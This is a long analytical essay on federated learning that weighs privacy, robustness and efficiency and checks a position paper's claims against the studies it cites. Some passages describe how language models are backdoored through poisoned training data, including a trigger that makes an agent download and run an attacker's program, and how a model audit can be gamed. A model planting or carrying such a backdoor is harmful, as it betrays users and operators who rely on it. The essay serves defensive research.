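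Attackers with different aims might also cooperate. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that an attacker can design poisoned data to make a model memorise more, which helps a partner find out whose records were in the training set. Differential privacy holds for every possible dataset, including a poisoned one, so it still limits what the partner can learn, though the limit is very loose with a budget of ε = 10.

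### A server with clean data of its own

A server that holds a small set of trustworthy data can compute its own gradient and compare every update with it. In FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues published in 2021, the server ignores updates that point away from this reference gradient, rescales the rest to the same length as the reference, and gives more weight to those that point in nearly the same direction. Because the server judges updates by its own gradient instead of relying on the majority, this can work even when most participants are malicious.

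Meng Hao and colleagues adapted the method in 2021 so that servers could run it without reading individual updates. With 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, their system lost at most 3% accuracy. They used cryptography instead of local noise. At ε = 1, local noise along the reference direction would have a standard deviation of 9.7 clipping lengths, while an honest gradient contributes at most one. Even an honest update that contributed the full clipping length would point away from the reference about 46% of the time, so the server would throw out almost half of the honest participants.

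Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) object in *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy*, the earlier version of their position paper, that the server may have no trustworthy data and that these defences assume participants' data is alike. A hospital with unusual patients would look like an attacker if the reference data came from a typical hospital. The error then depends on how far the reference gradient is from the honest average, however few attackers there are. The server's data also has to be good enough to serve as a reference, but not so plentiful that the server could train the model alone.

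### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy also limits what poisoned records can do, as Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu argued in 2019. Like any k changed records, k poisoned ones can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kε), ignoring δ. Suppose that without an attack, training produces a model that approves a certain fraudulent payment with probability 0.1%. At ε = 1, the guarantee becomes:

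| Poisoned records (k) | Largest factor e^k | Limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 20 | 485 million | None |

The protection is meaningful against one poisoned record and weak against five, and there is no protection by 20. A budget of ε = 0.1 would limit the probability to 0.74% even with 20 poisoned records, but few people train large models with so small a budget.

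Chulin Xie and colleagues applied the idea to federated learning in 2023, and certified that k malicious participants could not change a model's prediction. If the private training process gives the leading answer probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, this holds when k is below ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε), again ignoring δ. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, that allows one attacker at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. The limit doesn't grow with the number of participants, so in a large system it covers a tiny share of them.

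These are worst-case limits, and clipping and noise may well stop more attackers in practice. Under local DP, the guarantee also holds only if attackers add their noise honestly, because it covers changes to participants' data but not to the messages they send.

### When the number of poisoned documents matters more than the share

Realistic limits on attackers are usually expressed as percentages. That suits attacks on a model's overall quality, but backdoors behave differently. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, in a model that otherwise works normally.

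In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but none did so reliably with 100.

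For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, whereas the 0.1% that earlier researchers had assumed would have been about 155,000 documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes fine-tuning attacks in which tens of examples are often enough.

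This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger. Even if attackers write only a millionth of the corpus, they write all the text that contains the trigger, so adding clean text doesn't counteract their examples. The robustness theorems don't rule this out because they bound the average loss on honest data, which a backdoor barely changes.

Overall quality does depend on the share of training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. They proved that a smooth training objective would normally give an exponent of exactly 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponent was not a whole number and changed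 with model size and training time.

The count of 250 documents may apply only to simple backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder one, which would make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. The backdoor also had to survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 2,500, at most 1.7% of prompts led the agent to run the program even once in 32 attempts.

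Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, around 500,000 documents, raised this to about 93% for a model with four billion parameters when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was an unusual string of symbols, the attack worked on only about 10% of prompts. Larger models were more vulnerable when the poisoned share was held at 0.1%. The number of poisoned documents alone did not predict success, since 50,000 gave a success rate of 21% on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% on the larger one. Those were single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

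Neither group used federated learning, differential privacy or robust aggregation, so the number of malicious phones a backdoor would need is unknown. Clipping and random selection should make a backdoor harder to plant, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of theirs. Even if a system's average accuracy holds up when 0.01% of users are attackers, the same attackers may still be able to plant a phrase in a phone keyboard. Using differential privacy alone to stop 250 poisoned documents from changing the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e would require ε = 0.004 per document.

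### Which restrictions change the error

For each restriction, the table gives the order of the squared error that attackers add to one average of clipped gradients under local DP, in units of the squared clipping length.

| Restriction on attackers | Error they add | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | η²/ε² | |
| They add noise honestly | η² | The order: strict privacy no longer amplifies attacks |
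| They are a smaller share | η²/ε², with a smaller η | Only the size |
| They number at most f, however many people join | f²/(n²ε²) | The order: the error falls as n grows |
| They are active in a share q of rounds | About q²η²/ε² over the whole run | Only the size |
| The server has clean reference data | Squared distance from the reference gradient to the honest average | The order, but only if the check can avoid the noise |

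Honest noise is the most useful of these restrictions for the trilemma because it removes the interaction between privacy and robustness and needs no special aggregation rule. Assuming a smaller share of attackers can still reduce the error more in some systems. Lowering the share from 10% to 0.01% divides the error by a million, while honest noise at ε = 0.1 divides it by about 100.

Restricting the attacker never reduces the error that privacy alone causes. Assuming a weaker attacker therefore helps with surveys, small models and very large populations, where the noise from privacy is already tolerable. Large models with few participants need a relaxed privacy assumption instead.

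## Do deployed systems give up one of the three properties?

In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues also argue from practice. They describe four kinds of system and write that each pursues at most two of the three properties. Hospital consortia and phone keyboards have privacy and efficiency but little robustness, while vehicle fleets have robustness and efficiency but little privacy. Services that fine-tune a language model on each customer's own documents have privacy and some robustness, but they need more storage and cause delays. The researchers support their argument with a table of three attack experiments.

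Only one of the four cases involves a named product, Google's keyboard Gboard. Most of the damage figures come from attack papers, and several differ from the numbers in those papers.

### The three attacks in the table

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes the keyboard attack, and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes the language-model attack. The third row comes from the CafCor experiments by Allouah and colleagues.

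| Attack | In the position paper | In the original |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard backdoor | 20,000 participants, two malicious phones, 94% success despite secure aggregation and DP | 83,293 simulated users. One attacker gets almost 100% for a short time, and eight get 50% on average. No secure aggregation, and DP only in a separate test |
| Poisoned instructions | LLaMA-7B and "Stack-OF" data, 1% poisoned, 92% task failure | T5 models and the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, about 2% poisoned. The model rates 92.8% of negative texts with a trigger phrase as positive |
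| Clothing images | 100 participants, 10% malicious, "80% attack accuracy" | Accuracy of the defended model, not of the attack: 72% with five malicious participants out of 100 |

The clothing row has its meaning reversed. The main CafCor experiments used an attack that tries to lower accuracy in general, so there was no trigger success rate to measure. The figure close to 80% in the CafCor paper is the accuracy a model kept under attack, which counts in favour of the defence.

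### The keyboard backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated each Reddit user as a phone owner and trained a next-word model with 10 million parameters on their posts, with 100 users in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". (*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, still uses a version of this sentence.)

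Poisoned text alone works badly, because the server averages the attacker's update with 99 honest ones. The attacker therefore trains a model X that has the backdoor and otherwise behaves like the current model G, and sends

G + 100 · (X − G).

Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel one another, so dividing by 100 undoes the attacker's multiplication and the new shared model is approximately X. One attacker in one round brought the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without hurting ordinary predictions. The backdoor then faded as honest users kept training, faster for common sentences than for rare ones. To keep the backdoor's accuracy at 50% on average over 100 rounds, the attacker needed to control about eight of the 83,293 users. An attacker who only poisoned the training text needed 2.5% of users, or about 2,100, for the same effect.

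The main text has no experiment with two phones. The number 94% appears there only as the share of the model's weights that represent words.

Leaving secure aggregation out of the simulation matters little. With it, the server would compute the same average but could no longer detect an update 100 times too long.

Differential privacy makes the attack much harder, because clipping cancels the multiplication by 100. In the test with DP, the attacker needed to control about 50 of the round's 1,000 participants. For five of the ten trigger sentences, the backdoored model did not fit within the clipping limit. An attacker with eight phones would have one in about 9% of rounds. To have 50 in a typical round, the attacker would need to control about 4,200 of the 83,293 users.

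In this experiment the server added the DP noise after averaging, so the noise could not have hidden the malicious updates from the server, contrary to what Allouah and colleagues write. Privacy made the attack harder here, but clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also made ordinary predictions much less accurate.

A robust aggregation rule also reduced accuracy, even without an attack. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced the average with a median, it fell from 19.3% to 16.2%, on a task where the maximum is about 20%. They attribute the drop to differences between users. Rare words probably contribute, because each user changes the weights only for words they typed, so most updates for a rare word are zero, and so is the median. Krum, which adopts a single participant's update, made the backdoor easier to plant, because the attacker only had to submit a model close to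 the current one.

### A leak, not a backdoor

*Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) demonstrated a breach of privacy with no malicious phone involved, although the position paper says it reproduced this backdoor against Gboard "at production scale". The researchers took the next-word model out of the Gboard app, trained it offline on a public collection of text messages, and showed how a curious server could read those messages from one user's update.

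The model has one bias parameter for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Over a stretch of text, the gradient for word k is

(sum of the probabilities the model gave to k at each position) − (number of times k occurred).

A word the user never typed has a small positive gradient. A word typed once usually has a gradient near −1, because the model seldom expected it. The negative entries therefore show which words the user typed. For the message "learning online is not so private", exactly six entries stood out, one for each word. To recover the order, Suliman and Leith had the updated model generate sentences from the recovered words and kept those that the update had made much more predictable.

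The attack recovered words from up to 256 sentences at a time, whether the phone trained in one pass or many. It did not recover words outside the dictionary. Noise added on the phone stopped the attack only at levels that also made the model useless, which agrees with the theory of local differential privacy for a model of this size.

The attack is a good reason to hide individual updates from the server. Suliman and Leith noted that Gboard did not yet use secure aggregation in 2022. They doubted that it would help much, since Google would run both the server and the directory of keys.

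### Poisoned instructions and personal models

Wan and colleagues studied models that learn to follow instructions from examples that anyone may contribute. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and spread 100 poisoned examples over five of them. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labelled "positive". On 13 tasks not seen in training, the three-billion-parameter version rated 92.8% of negative texts about Bond as positive. Its accuracy on other text did not change. Poisoned examples with correct labels also worked, but the rate fell to 55.6%.

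Allouah and colleagues write that "a single poisoned instruction" was enough to steer a model across hundreds of tasks. But Wan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, tested between 20 and 400 poisoned examples, and needed at least 100 when the labels had to be correct. In a broader experiment, which made models produce gibberish on 119 unseen tasks, they put at least five examples into each task they poisoned.

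They also tried two defences:

| Defence | Negative texts about Bond rated positive | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples that the model fits worst | 35.2% | 3.0 points |
| Stop training after two passes instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5 points |

Robustness lowers accuracy here, as it did for the keyboard. But one party held all the data and used no privacy mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show whether privacy was an obstacle.

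In the position paper's fourth case, a service trains a separate adapter (a small add-on to a common model) on each customer's own documents, whereas Wan and colleagues poisoned one model that many people share. A customer who uploads poisoned text spoils only their own adapter, and no adapter can leak another customer's documents. Customers must still trust the provider, and the common model may itself be poisoned.

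The position paper treats efficiency as the property that is given up. A million adapters of 10 megabytes each do take up 10 terabytes, but a few hard disks can hold that.

### Hospitals and vehicles

According to the position paper, an attacker who poisons 10% of hospitals can push a pneumonia classifier from 85% accuracy to below chance without being detected, and DP noise makes matters worse. The source is Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022). *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* divided 191,456 chest X-rays equally among ten simulated participants and used no DP. It measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than one without it, averaged over 13 conditions. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

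With plain averaging, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.69 when one participant in ten flipped its labels. It fell to 0.50 only when four participants were malicious and some or all of them sent random noise. The paper's own rule, which gives less weight to updates unusually far from the others, scored between 0.67 and 0.69 in the same tests. On skin images, it held up until more than half of the participants were malicious.

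Hospitals are still vulnerable. *DISBELIEVE* (2023) reports attacks on three public medical datasets that defeated distance-based defences by keeping each malicious update within the range of distances found between honest ones. But this is a weakness of robust rules, and it exists even without a privacy requirement.

For a consortium of this size, theory suggests that privacy need not weaken robustness if the guarantee covers individual patients instead of whole hospitals. The position paper mentions 20 to 100 hospitals and budgets of ε between 1 and 3. With 100 hospitals, ε = 2 and the 431,080-parameter network from earlier examples, the error from privacy is about 11 if the guarantee covers everything a hospital contributes, even with a trusted server. That is worse than always answering zero. If the guarantee covers one patient's record and each hospital has 1,000 records, the error is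 about 0.001 even when every hospital adds its own noise. With ten malicious hospitals, the interaction term is below a millionth. Noise that small barely interferes with a filter such as CAF, which takes a fraction of a second per round. The main obstacle is the differences between hospitals, not the privacy noise.

The vehicle fleet example has the least evidence. Allouah and colleagues cite a survey of federated learning for the Internet of Things, but they don't name a fleet, a robust rule that a fleet uses or an attack that one withstood. They argue that vehicles must give up privacy because updates have to make the round trip in under 100 milliseconds. Training has no such deadline, unlike warnings about a braking car ahead, because a car can drive on yesterday's model and upload its update overnight. Even under that deadline, adding noise to a few hundred thousand numbers takes only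 milliseconds.

### What Gboard protects, and from whom

Gboard is the only case with papers by its operator. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that selects hundreds to thousands of phones per round, immediately averages their updates and discards the originals. The privacy guarantee is user-level. Google's algorithm, DP-FTRL, adds noise to the running total of updates, so it does not depend on picking phones uniformly at random, which is hard when phones come and go.

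Google states its privacy budgets as ρ, from a variant of DP that limits the Rényi divergence of every order α to ρα. The table converts these budgets, and its last column gives the success rate of an ideal attacker who sees every version of the model and must decide which of two possible histories a user typed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Next-word model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Attacker is right at most |
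|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, February 2022 | 0.81 | 9.4 | 74% |
| US English, early 2023 | 1.31 | 12.3 | 79% |
| US English, June 2023, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 5.0 | 64% |

The position paper's "ε < 10" is thus roughly right, though not for every model. These guarantees are far stronger than those in the CafCor experiments, where the same attacker would be right about 98% of the time. But each budget covers a single model, so the budgets add up for a user whose phone helps train several.

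The stricter privacy budget of June 2023 did not make suggestions worse. Zhang and colleagues credit better pre-training on public web text and a better policy for how often each phone takes part. Google's engineers also found that it is harder to keep both privacy and accuracy in languages with fewer users, as the error formula for a trusted server predicts.

Most of these guarantees depend on trusting Google, because the server sees the individual updates and adds the noise. Access controls and code reviews protect those updates. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty private models in use, two of which had also used secure aggregation. The position paper presents secure aggregation as part of the standard design. It also reports that each phone uploads less than 40 kilobytes per round, which would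 be about a tenth of a bit per parameter for a language model with three million parameters.

Gboard has some defences against malicious phones, so the position paper's description of its robustness as "unaddressed" is too strong. Each phone must present a token showing that it is a genuine device running genuine software, a check Google introduced to guard against botnets. Clipping limits the influence of any one phone, and public pre-training means that a model does not start from users' data alone. But Zhang and colleagues report no test with malicious phones. Under secure aggregation, the server can no longer check the length of each phone's update, so it relies on the phone's software to clip correctly.

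Google has since added other ways to find words missing from its dictionaries. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) describes a system that combines local DP on the phones with anonymous aggregation, reducing the privacy budget for the published US English list to ε = 0.315. In 2025 Google moved such work into secure enclaves and reported finding 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Zhang and colleagues had named enclaves in 2023 as a way for outsiders to verify Google's claims.

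### Missing is not the same as impossible

A system may lack a property because its builders did not need it, chose not to spend the resources on it or never tested for it. The gap supports a trilemma only if they could not have added the property while keeping the other two. Checking this requires adding the missing property and measuring how the other two change.

In theory, Gboard could have passed that test. While its server saw individual updates, it could have trimmed them before adding noise. With 1,000 phones in a round, discarding the ten highest and ten lowest values of each parameter would have required about 2% more noise. Filtering updates of three million parameters with CAF would have taken about half a second at a trillion operations per second. Neither the lower bounds nor the running times ruled this out. The likely drawback is worse suggestions for rare words, but nobody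 has published a measurement of it. Google did give up the ability to inspect updates when it adopted secure aggregation. Enclaves could restore that ability for users who trust the chip.

The four cases also fall outside the trilemma as Allouah and colleagues define it. Their claim assumes a worst-case threat model, but Gboard's users trust Google to add the noise, customers of a fine-tuning service trust the provider, and hospitals in a consortium usually trust one another to some extent. These systems had already relaxed the assumptions that are supposed to cause the conflict, so if they lack robustness, something else is the cause.

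### The price of privacy in large models

Large language models give better evidence of a cost, even with a trusted trainer and no attackers. In private training, the trainer clips the gradient of each sequence of text to length C, adds up the gradients for a batch of B sequences, adds noise with standard deviation zC to each of the d parameters, and divides by B. The noise in the result has a length of about

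zC√d / B.

For a billion parameters and z = 1, a batch of 1,000 sequences leaves noise about 32 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With a batch of 500,000, the noise is about 6% as long as that gradient, but each step takes 500 times as much computation.

This exchange has a limit because larger batches use each sequence more often, so the trainer must raise z to keep the same budget. Eventually z has to grow in proportion to B, and more computation per step no longer helps. The noise then depends on the number of steps, the budget and the amount of data. Ryan McKenna and colleagues at Google measured these relationships in 2025 and turned them into scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's quality from its computation, data and privacy budget. Under DP, a fixed amount of computation is best used to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

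Allouah and colleagues cite this work as showing that designers of larger models may have to weaken privacy. That holds when data and computation are fixed, but a designer with more of either can use it to keep the same privacy budget. The result is therefore a trade-off that doesn't force designers to give up one of the three properties.

Google used the scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters that it released in September 2025. Its privacy budget is ε = 2 at a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, and its quality is close to that of GPT-2, a slightly larger model that OpenAI trained without DP in 2019. Training with DP therefore set quality back by about five years at that size. Gboard's much smaller models lost almost no quality, because they are first trained on public text and their task is simpler.

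VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not one person. Someone whose details appear in 50 sequences has a combined privacy budget of ε = 100, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The guarantee weakens just as quickly when more sequences are poisoned, so a developer who also wants robustness has to get it from something other than the privacy noise.

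## When is a relaxed threat model justified, and how should it be reported?

Most systems in use already assume something weaker than the worst case, and Allouah and colleagues want designers to make such choices openly. They argue that worst-case models "often overshoot practical needs", because many attackers cannot coordinate fully and many systems include a party that people can reasonably trust. The extra caution makes a system worse for everyone even if nobody attacks, as with the loss of accuracy under local DP.

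### The price of guarding against rare attacks

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris work out when a defence is worth using. They mostly consider attacks on trained models, in which someone alters an input to get a wrong answer, but their reasoning applies to any defence that lowers accuracy.

They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z, when a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

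z = A · p.

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A = 95% and p = 1% of a million inputs are attacked. The model makes 49,500 errors on the other inputs and gets all 10,000 attacked ones wrong, for a total of 59,500. A robust model makes the same number of errors at 94.05% accuracy, so it is worth using only if its accuracy is within about one percentage point of the ordinary model's. Robust training also takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If this adds a million dollars and the robust model reaches 94.5% accuracy over ten million inputs, it avoids 45,000 errors, so the extra spending is justified only if an average error costs more than about 22 dollars.

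The one-point limit comes from assuming that a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. By the same formula, the robust model breaks even at 86% accuracy if an attack costs ten times as much, and at 47% if it costs 100 times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad.

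They put the probability of poisoning near zero for the average company. They looked for real cases in which attackers poisoned a model without full knowledge of it and found none. They recommend ordinary security measures, such as keeping old copies of the data and signing each training example together with its label so that later tampering can be detected.

These remedies are less suited to federated learning than to a company that collects its own data, because a malicious participant can sign its own false data. In Raff and colleagues' eight case studies, robust methods were most useful where thieves had already stolen data, or where the company shipped its model to users who could take it apart, as researchers did with the antivirus product Cylance. A federated server likewise sends the whole model to participants in every round. Raff and colleagues also expect attackers to try something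 else if an attack requires changing a lot of data, but Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with only 250 documents.

Raff and colleagues recommend robust methods to governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build on. They say hospitals mostly face ransomware, because it pays better than attacking a model. They also expect attacks on models to become the cheapest way to break in once companies have fixed their other weaknesses. The p in the formula therefore depends on what defenders do, so a company can't measure it once and keep relying on that value.

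### When an assumption fails

Nobody can withdraw leaked medical records, while an operator who discovers a poisoned model can replace it, although participants may have used up their privacy budgets by then. The protection that noise provides also lasts, whereas trust in a server must hold for as long as the server keeps the updates. The 2025 attacks on secure enclaves showed that such trust can fail.

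This is a reason to relax assumptions about attackers who corrupt the model before relaxing assumptions about who may see the data. But when few participants train a large model, most of the error comes from the privacy noise, so designers gain the most from relaxing the privacy assumptions, which is riskier. The rule also has exceptions, such as hidden backdoors, which can do harm for years before anyone finds them.

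Threat models often consider attackers one at a time, but attackers can help one another. Duddu and colleagues reviewed 28 papers in which poisoning during training made a later attack easier, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helped another. They then tested five combinations that nobody had tried:

| First attack | Attack it might help | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
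| Copy the model by querying it | Tell whether 45% or 55% of the training photographs show one sex | 70% | 99% |
| Reconstruct training records | Tell whether 50% or 90% show one sex | 63% | 88% |
| Reconstruct training records | Infer a sensitive attribute of a person (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reconstruct training records | Identify who was in the training set, with few false alarms | 1.5% | 3.5% at best |
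| Poison the training data | Copy the model | 56% accuracy for the copy | 35% |

The first three rows come from a collection of celebrity photographs, and the others from standard image sets. The last combination backfired, as predicted, but the poisoning had already cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so there was less to copy. The reconstruction attack is the most relevant to federated learning, since it needs access to gradients, which a curious server has. A consortium that lets its server see updates, trusting it not to share them, would be exposed to this attack.

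These results are a good argument against threat models that list attacks separately, but a weaker argument against relaxing trust, because a differential privacy guarantee already covers attackers who pool what they know. A relaxed guarantee can also deal with collusion explicitly. When Allouah and colleagues proved one for CafCor, they specified which secrets the server may have learned.

### A correct proof with a false premise

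Cryptographic proofs can replace some trust, but they rest on assumptions of their own. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an insurer's model judges claims accurately, but the insurer wants to keep the model secret. The insurer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that the model scores well on a set of test cases, without revealing anything else about it.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an insurer that wants to deny claims could pass an audit. If the insurer sees the test cases in advance, it puts them in its training data with the right answers and surrounds each one with nearly identical cases marked "deny". It then trains a decision tree in the normal way. The tree is right on the test cases and denies almost everything else. In experiments, models built along these lines scored over 99% in the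 audit and less than 30% on fresh cases from the same population. Of nine published certification schemes, three were vulnerable as described, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data.

A proof that a company trained its model with differential privacy has a similar gap. It shows that the company clipped the gradients and added the noise correctly, but the company still chooses the data. If the company includes one person's record ten times, a certificate for ε = 1 guarantees that person only ε = 10, and the company can do this without knowing anything about the audit.

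Luck and colleagues propose a simple repair for accuracy, in which the company commits cryptographically to its model before the auditor draws the test cases. With 10,000 fresh cases, a model whose true error is more than four percentage points above the limit passes less than once in 1,000 audits. The repair doesn't work for the privacy certificate, because the auditor doesn't choose the data. They suggest that each person could sign their own record so that duplicates show up, but leave an efficient version to future work.

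The cryptography in these schemes was sound, but the designers had assumed, often without writing it down, that the company would not know the test cases or that each person would appear once. Supporters of relaxed threat models can fairly reply that worst-case models have unwritten assumptions too, usually that the server follows the protocol, that fewer than half of the participants are malicious, and that every phone's noise generator works. If a worst-case guarantee ruins the trained model, the operator will probably choose a huge ε or no guarantee at all.

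### Guarantees that promise less than they seem to

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem with certified robustness, a proof that no change to an input below a certain size will change the model's answer. The proof doesn't show that the answer was right. If an attacker has already pushed an input well into the wrong category, the wrong answer can be certified. A model that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where to search, and that a company that trusts the certificates as a guarantee may drop its other defences.

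The theorems on robust training invite the same mistake, because they don't rule out backdoors.

Vague threat models also make it hard to compare defences or tell whether they are improving. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers who attacked image classifiers used to work with exact rules, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Even that problem remains largely unsolved. With language models, attackers may type anything, and nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer. Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it studies real-world security or a well-defined formal problem.

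A worst-case threat model has the advantage of being exact, but a relaxed one can be exact too. "Attackers with limited coordination" is too vague to test, but researchers can design attacks and prove guarantees for a model that specifies "at most 5% of participants, who can falsify their data but cannot skip adding the noise."

### Fifty hospitals and a regulator

Suppose 50 hospitals with 1,000 patients each want to train a model together at ε = 1. One hospital may be compromised, and the health regulator has offered to run the server. The hospitals could each add enough noise that they need not trust the server, share secret noise in pairs as in CafCor, or send the regulator their raw updates. The table gives the error from privacy for each arrangement, up to constants, on a scale where a server that always answers zero has an error of at most 1. It assumes that patient-level protection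 shrinks CafCor's error in the same way as it does in the other two arrangements.

| Who protects the data | 431,080 parameters, protecting a whole hospital | 30 parameters, protecting a whole hospital | 431,080 parameters, protecting one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 8,600 | 0.6 | 0.009 |
| Pairs of hospitals with shared secrets | 345 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| The regulator | 172 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

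If the large model has to hide everything a hospital contributes, no arrangement works. Trusting the regulator reduces the error 50-fold, but the model is still far worse than useless, so the hospitals would expose their updates without getting a usable model. For a simple risk score with 30 parameters, trusting the regulator turns an unusable model into a good one, although shared secrets achieve most of the same improvement.

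For most consortia, the last column matters more. Hospitals already hold their own patients' records, so a patient who trusts the hospital needs protection only from everyone else. In that column, the noise is small even if the hospitals trust nobody. The compromised hospital can add an error of up to about 0.02 by hiding among the differences between honest hospitals, and no choice in the table reduces that. If honest hospitals differ moderately, so that this error is 0.01, trusting the regulator lowers the total from about 0.019 to 0.010. Shared secrets give almost the same gain, and so would having 5,000 patients per hospital. With only 300 patients each, the noise that hospitals add on their own would cause an error of about 0.1, so sharing secrets or trusting the regulator would be much more attractive.

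The risks differ more than the errors do. If an intruder breaks into the regulator's server while it holds raw updates, the intruder sees the updates of all 50 hospitals. With shared secrets, a compromised hospital can give the server the 49 seeds it shares with the others, but each honest hospital still shares 48 seeds that the server doesn't know. The regulator could run the required directory of keys without seeing any updates, provided that somebody else runs the server. If each hospital adds its own noise, its patients keep ε = 1 no matter who is dishonest. None of these arrangements protects the patients of the compromised hospital, because the intruder can read their records directly.

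The hospitals must also decide how many malicious members to plan for. The computation required is no reason to go without a filter such as CAF, but the filter's guarantee gets looser as the planned number rises. The factor κ, which multiplies the variation among the honest hospitals, is 0.13 for one malicious hospital, 0.44 for three and 0.84 for five. If the consortium plans for one malicious hospital and there are two, the guarantee no longer applies. Planning for three seems sensible, because several hospitals might run the same supplier's software.

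I therefore expect such a consortium to do best with patient-level noise at each hospital, a filter at the server and a regulator that checks who may join. Outsiders might still learn something about a hospital as a whole, such as an unusual case mix. A hospital that cannot accept this risk should not join to train a large model.

### Writing the assumptions down

Allouah and colleagues propose that designers disclose their threat model in five fields. In their example, attackers control up to 5% of participants and coordinate fully, the server is honest-but-curious, an accuracy loss of up to 10% is acceptable, and the evaluation covers 100 rounds with 10,000 users whose data all come from the same distribution.

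The form is short and would have prevented some confusion in this field. It would catch a system that claims robustness against one attacker and privacy against another. But the example leaves out whether the attackers must add their noise honestly, which can change their damage 100-fold at ε = 0.1. It also omits whether ε protects a record or a person, and what remains if an assumption fails. The choice of users with identical data is the easiest test for any robust rule. For the 50 hospitals, the form could look like this, with two fields added at the end:

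| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attackers' capability | Up to three hospitals send any update they like, in every round |
| Collusion | They cooperate with one another and with the server |
| Trusted parties | Each hospital, with its own patients' records; the regulator, to admit only real hospitals; the server, to follow the protocol |
| Acceptable failure | Accuracy falls by at most two percentage points |
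| Evaluation | All training rounds, with the hospitals' real differences and attacks designed to evade this filter |
| What ε protects | One patient's record at one hospital, with ε = 1 for the whole training run |
| If an assumption is false | With four malicious hospitals, no guarantee of accuracy; with a dishonest server, the model may be ruined but ε still holds; a patient treated at three hospitals has ε = 3 |

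The last row takes the most work to fill in, and it is the one that patients and hospital managers most need.

Allouah and colleagues also want privacy, robustness and efficiency reported side by side for every defence. Their sample entry for a language model lists ε = 10 with "5% membership inference accuracy", at most a 10% loss of accuracy when 1% of participants are malicious, and 40 kilobytes per participant per round, with four hours of training. The membership inference figure can't be right as written. Membership inference means guessing whether a record was in the training data, and a coin flip is right half the time. An attacker who was right only 5% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 95% of the time. The intended figure is probably five percentage points better than chance.

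A joint table is still a good idea if all its entries come from the same system under the same attack. Otherwise a developer could report privacy from a noisy run and accuracy from a clean one. Accuracy should also have its own column. The proposal counts the accuracy gap to an undefended model as efficiency and the accuracy lost under attack as robustness, which makes the total accuracy loss for users hard to see.

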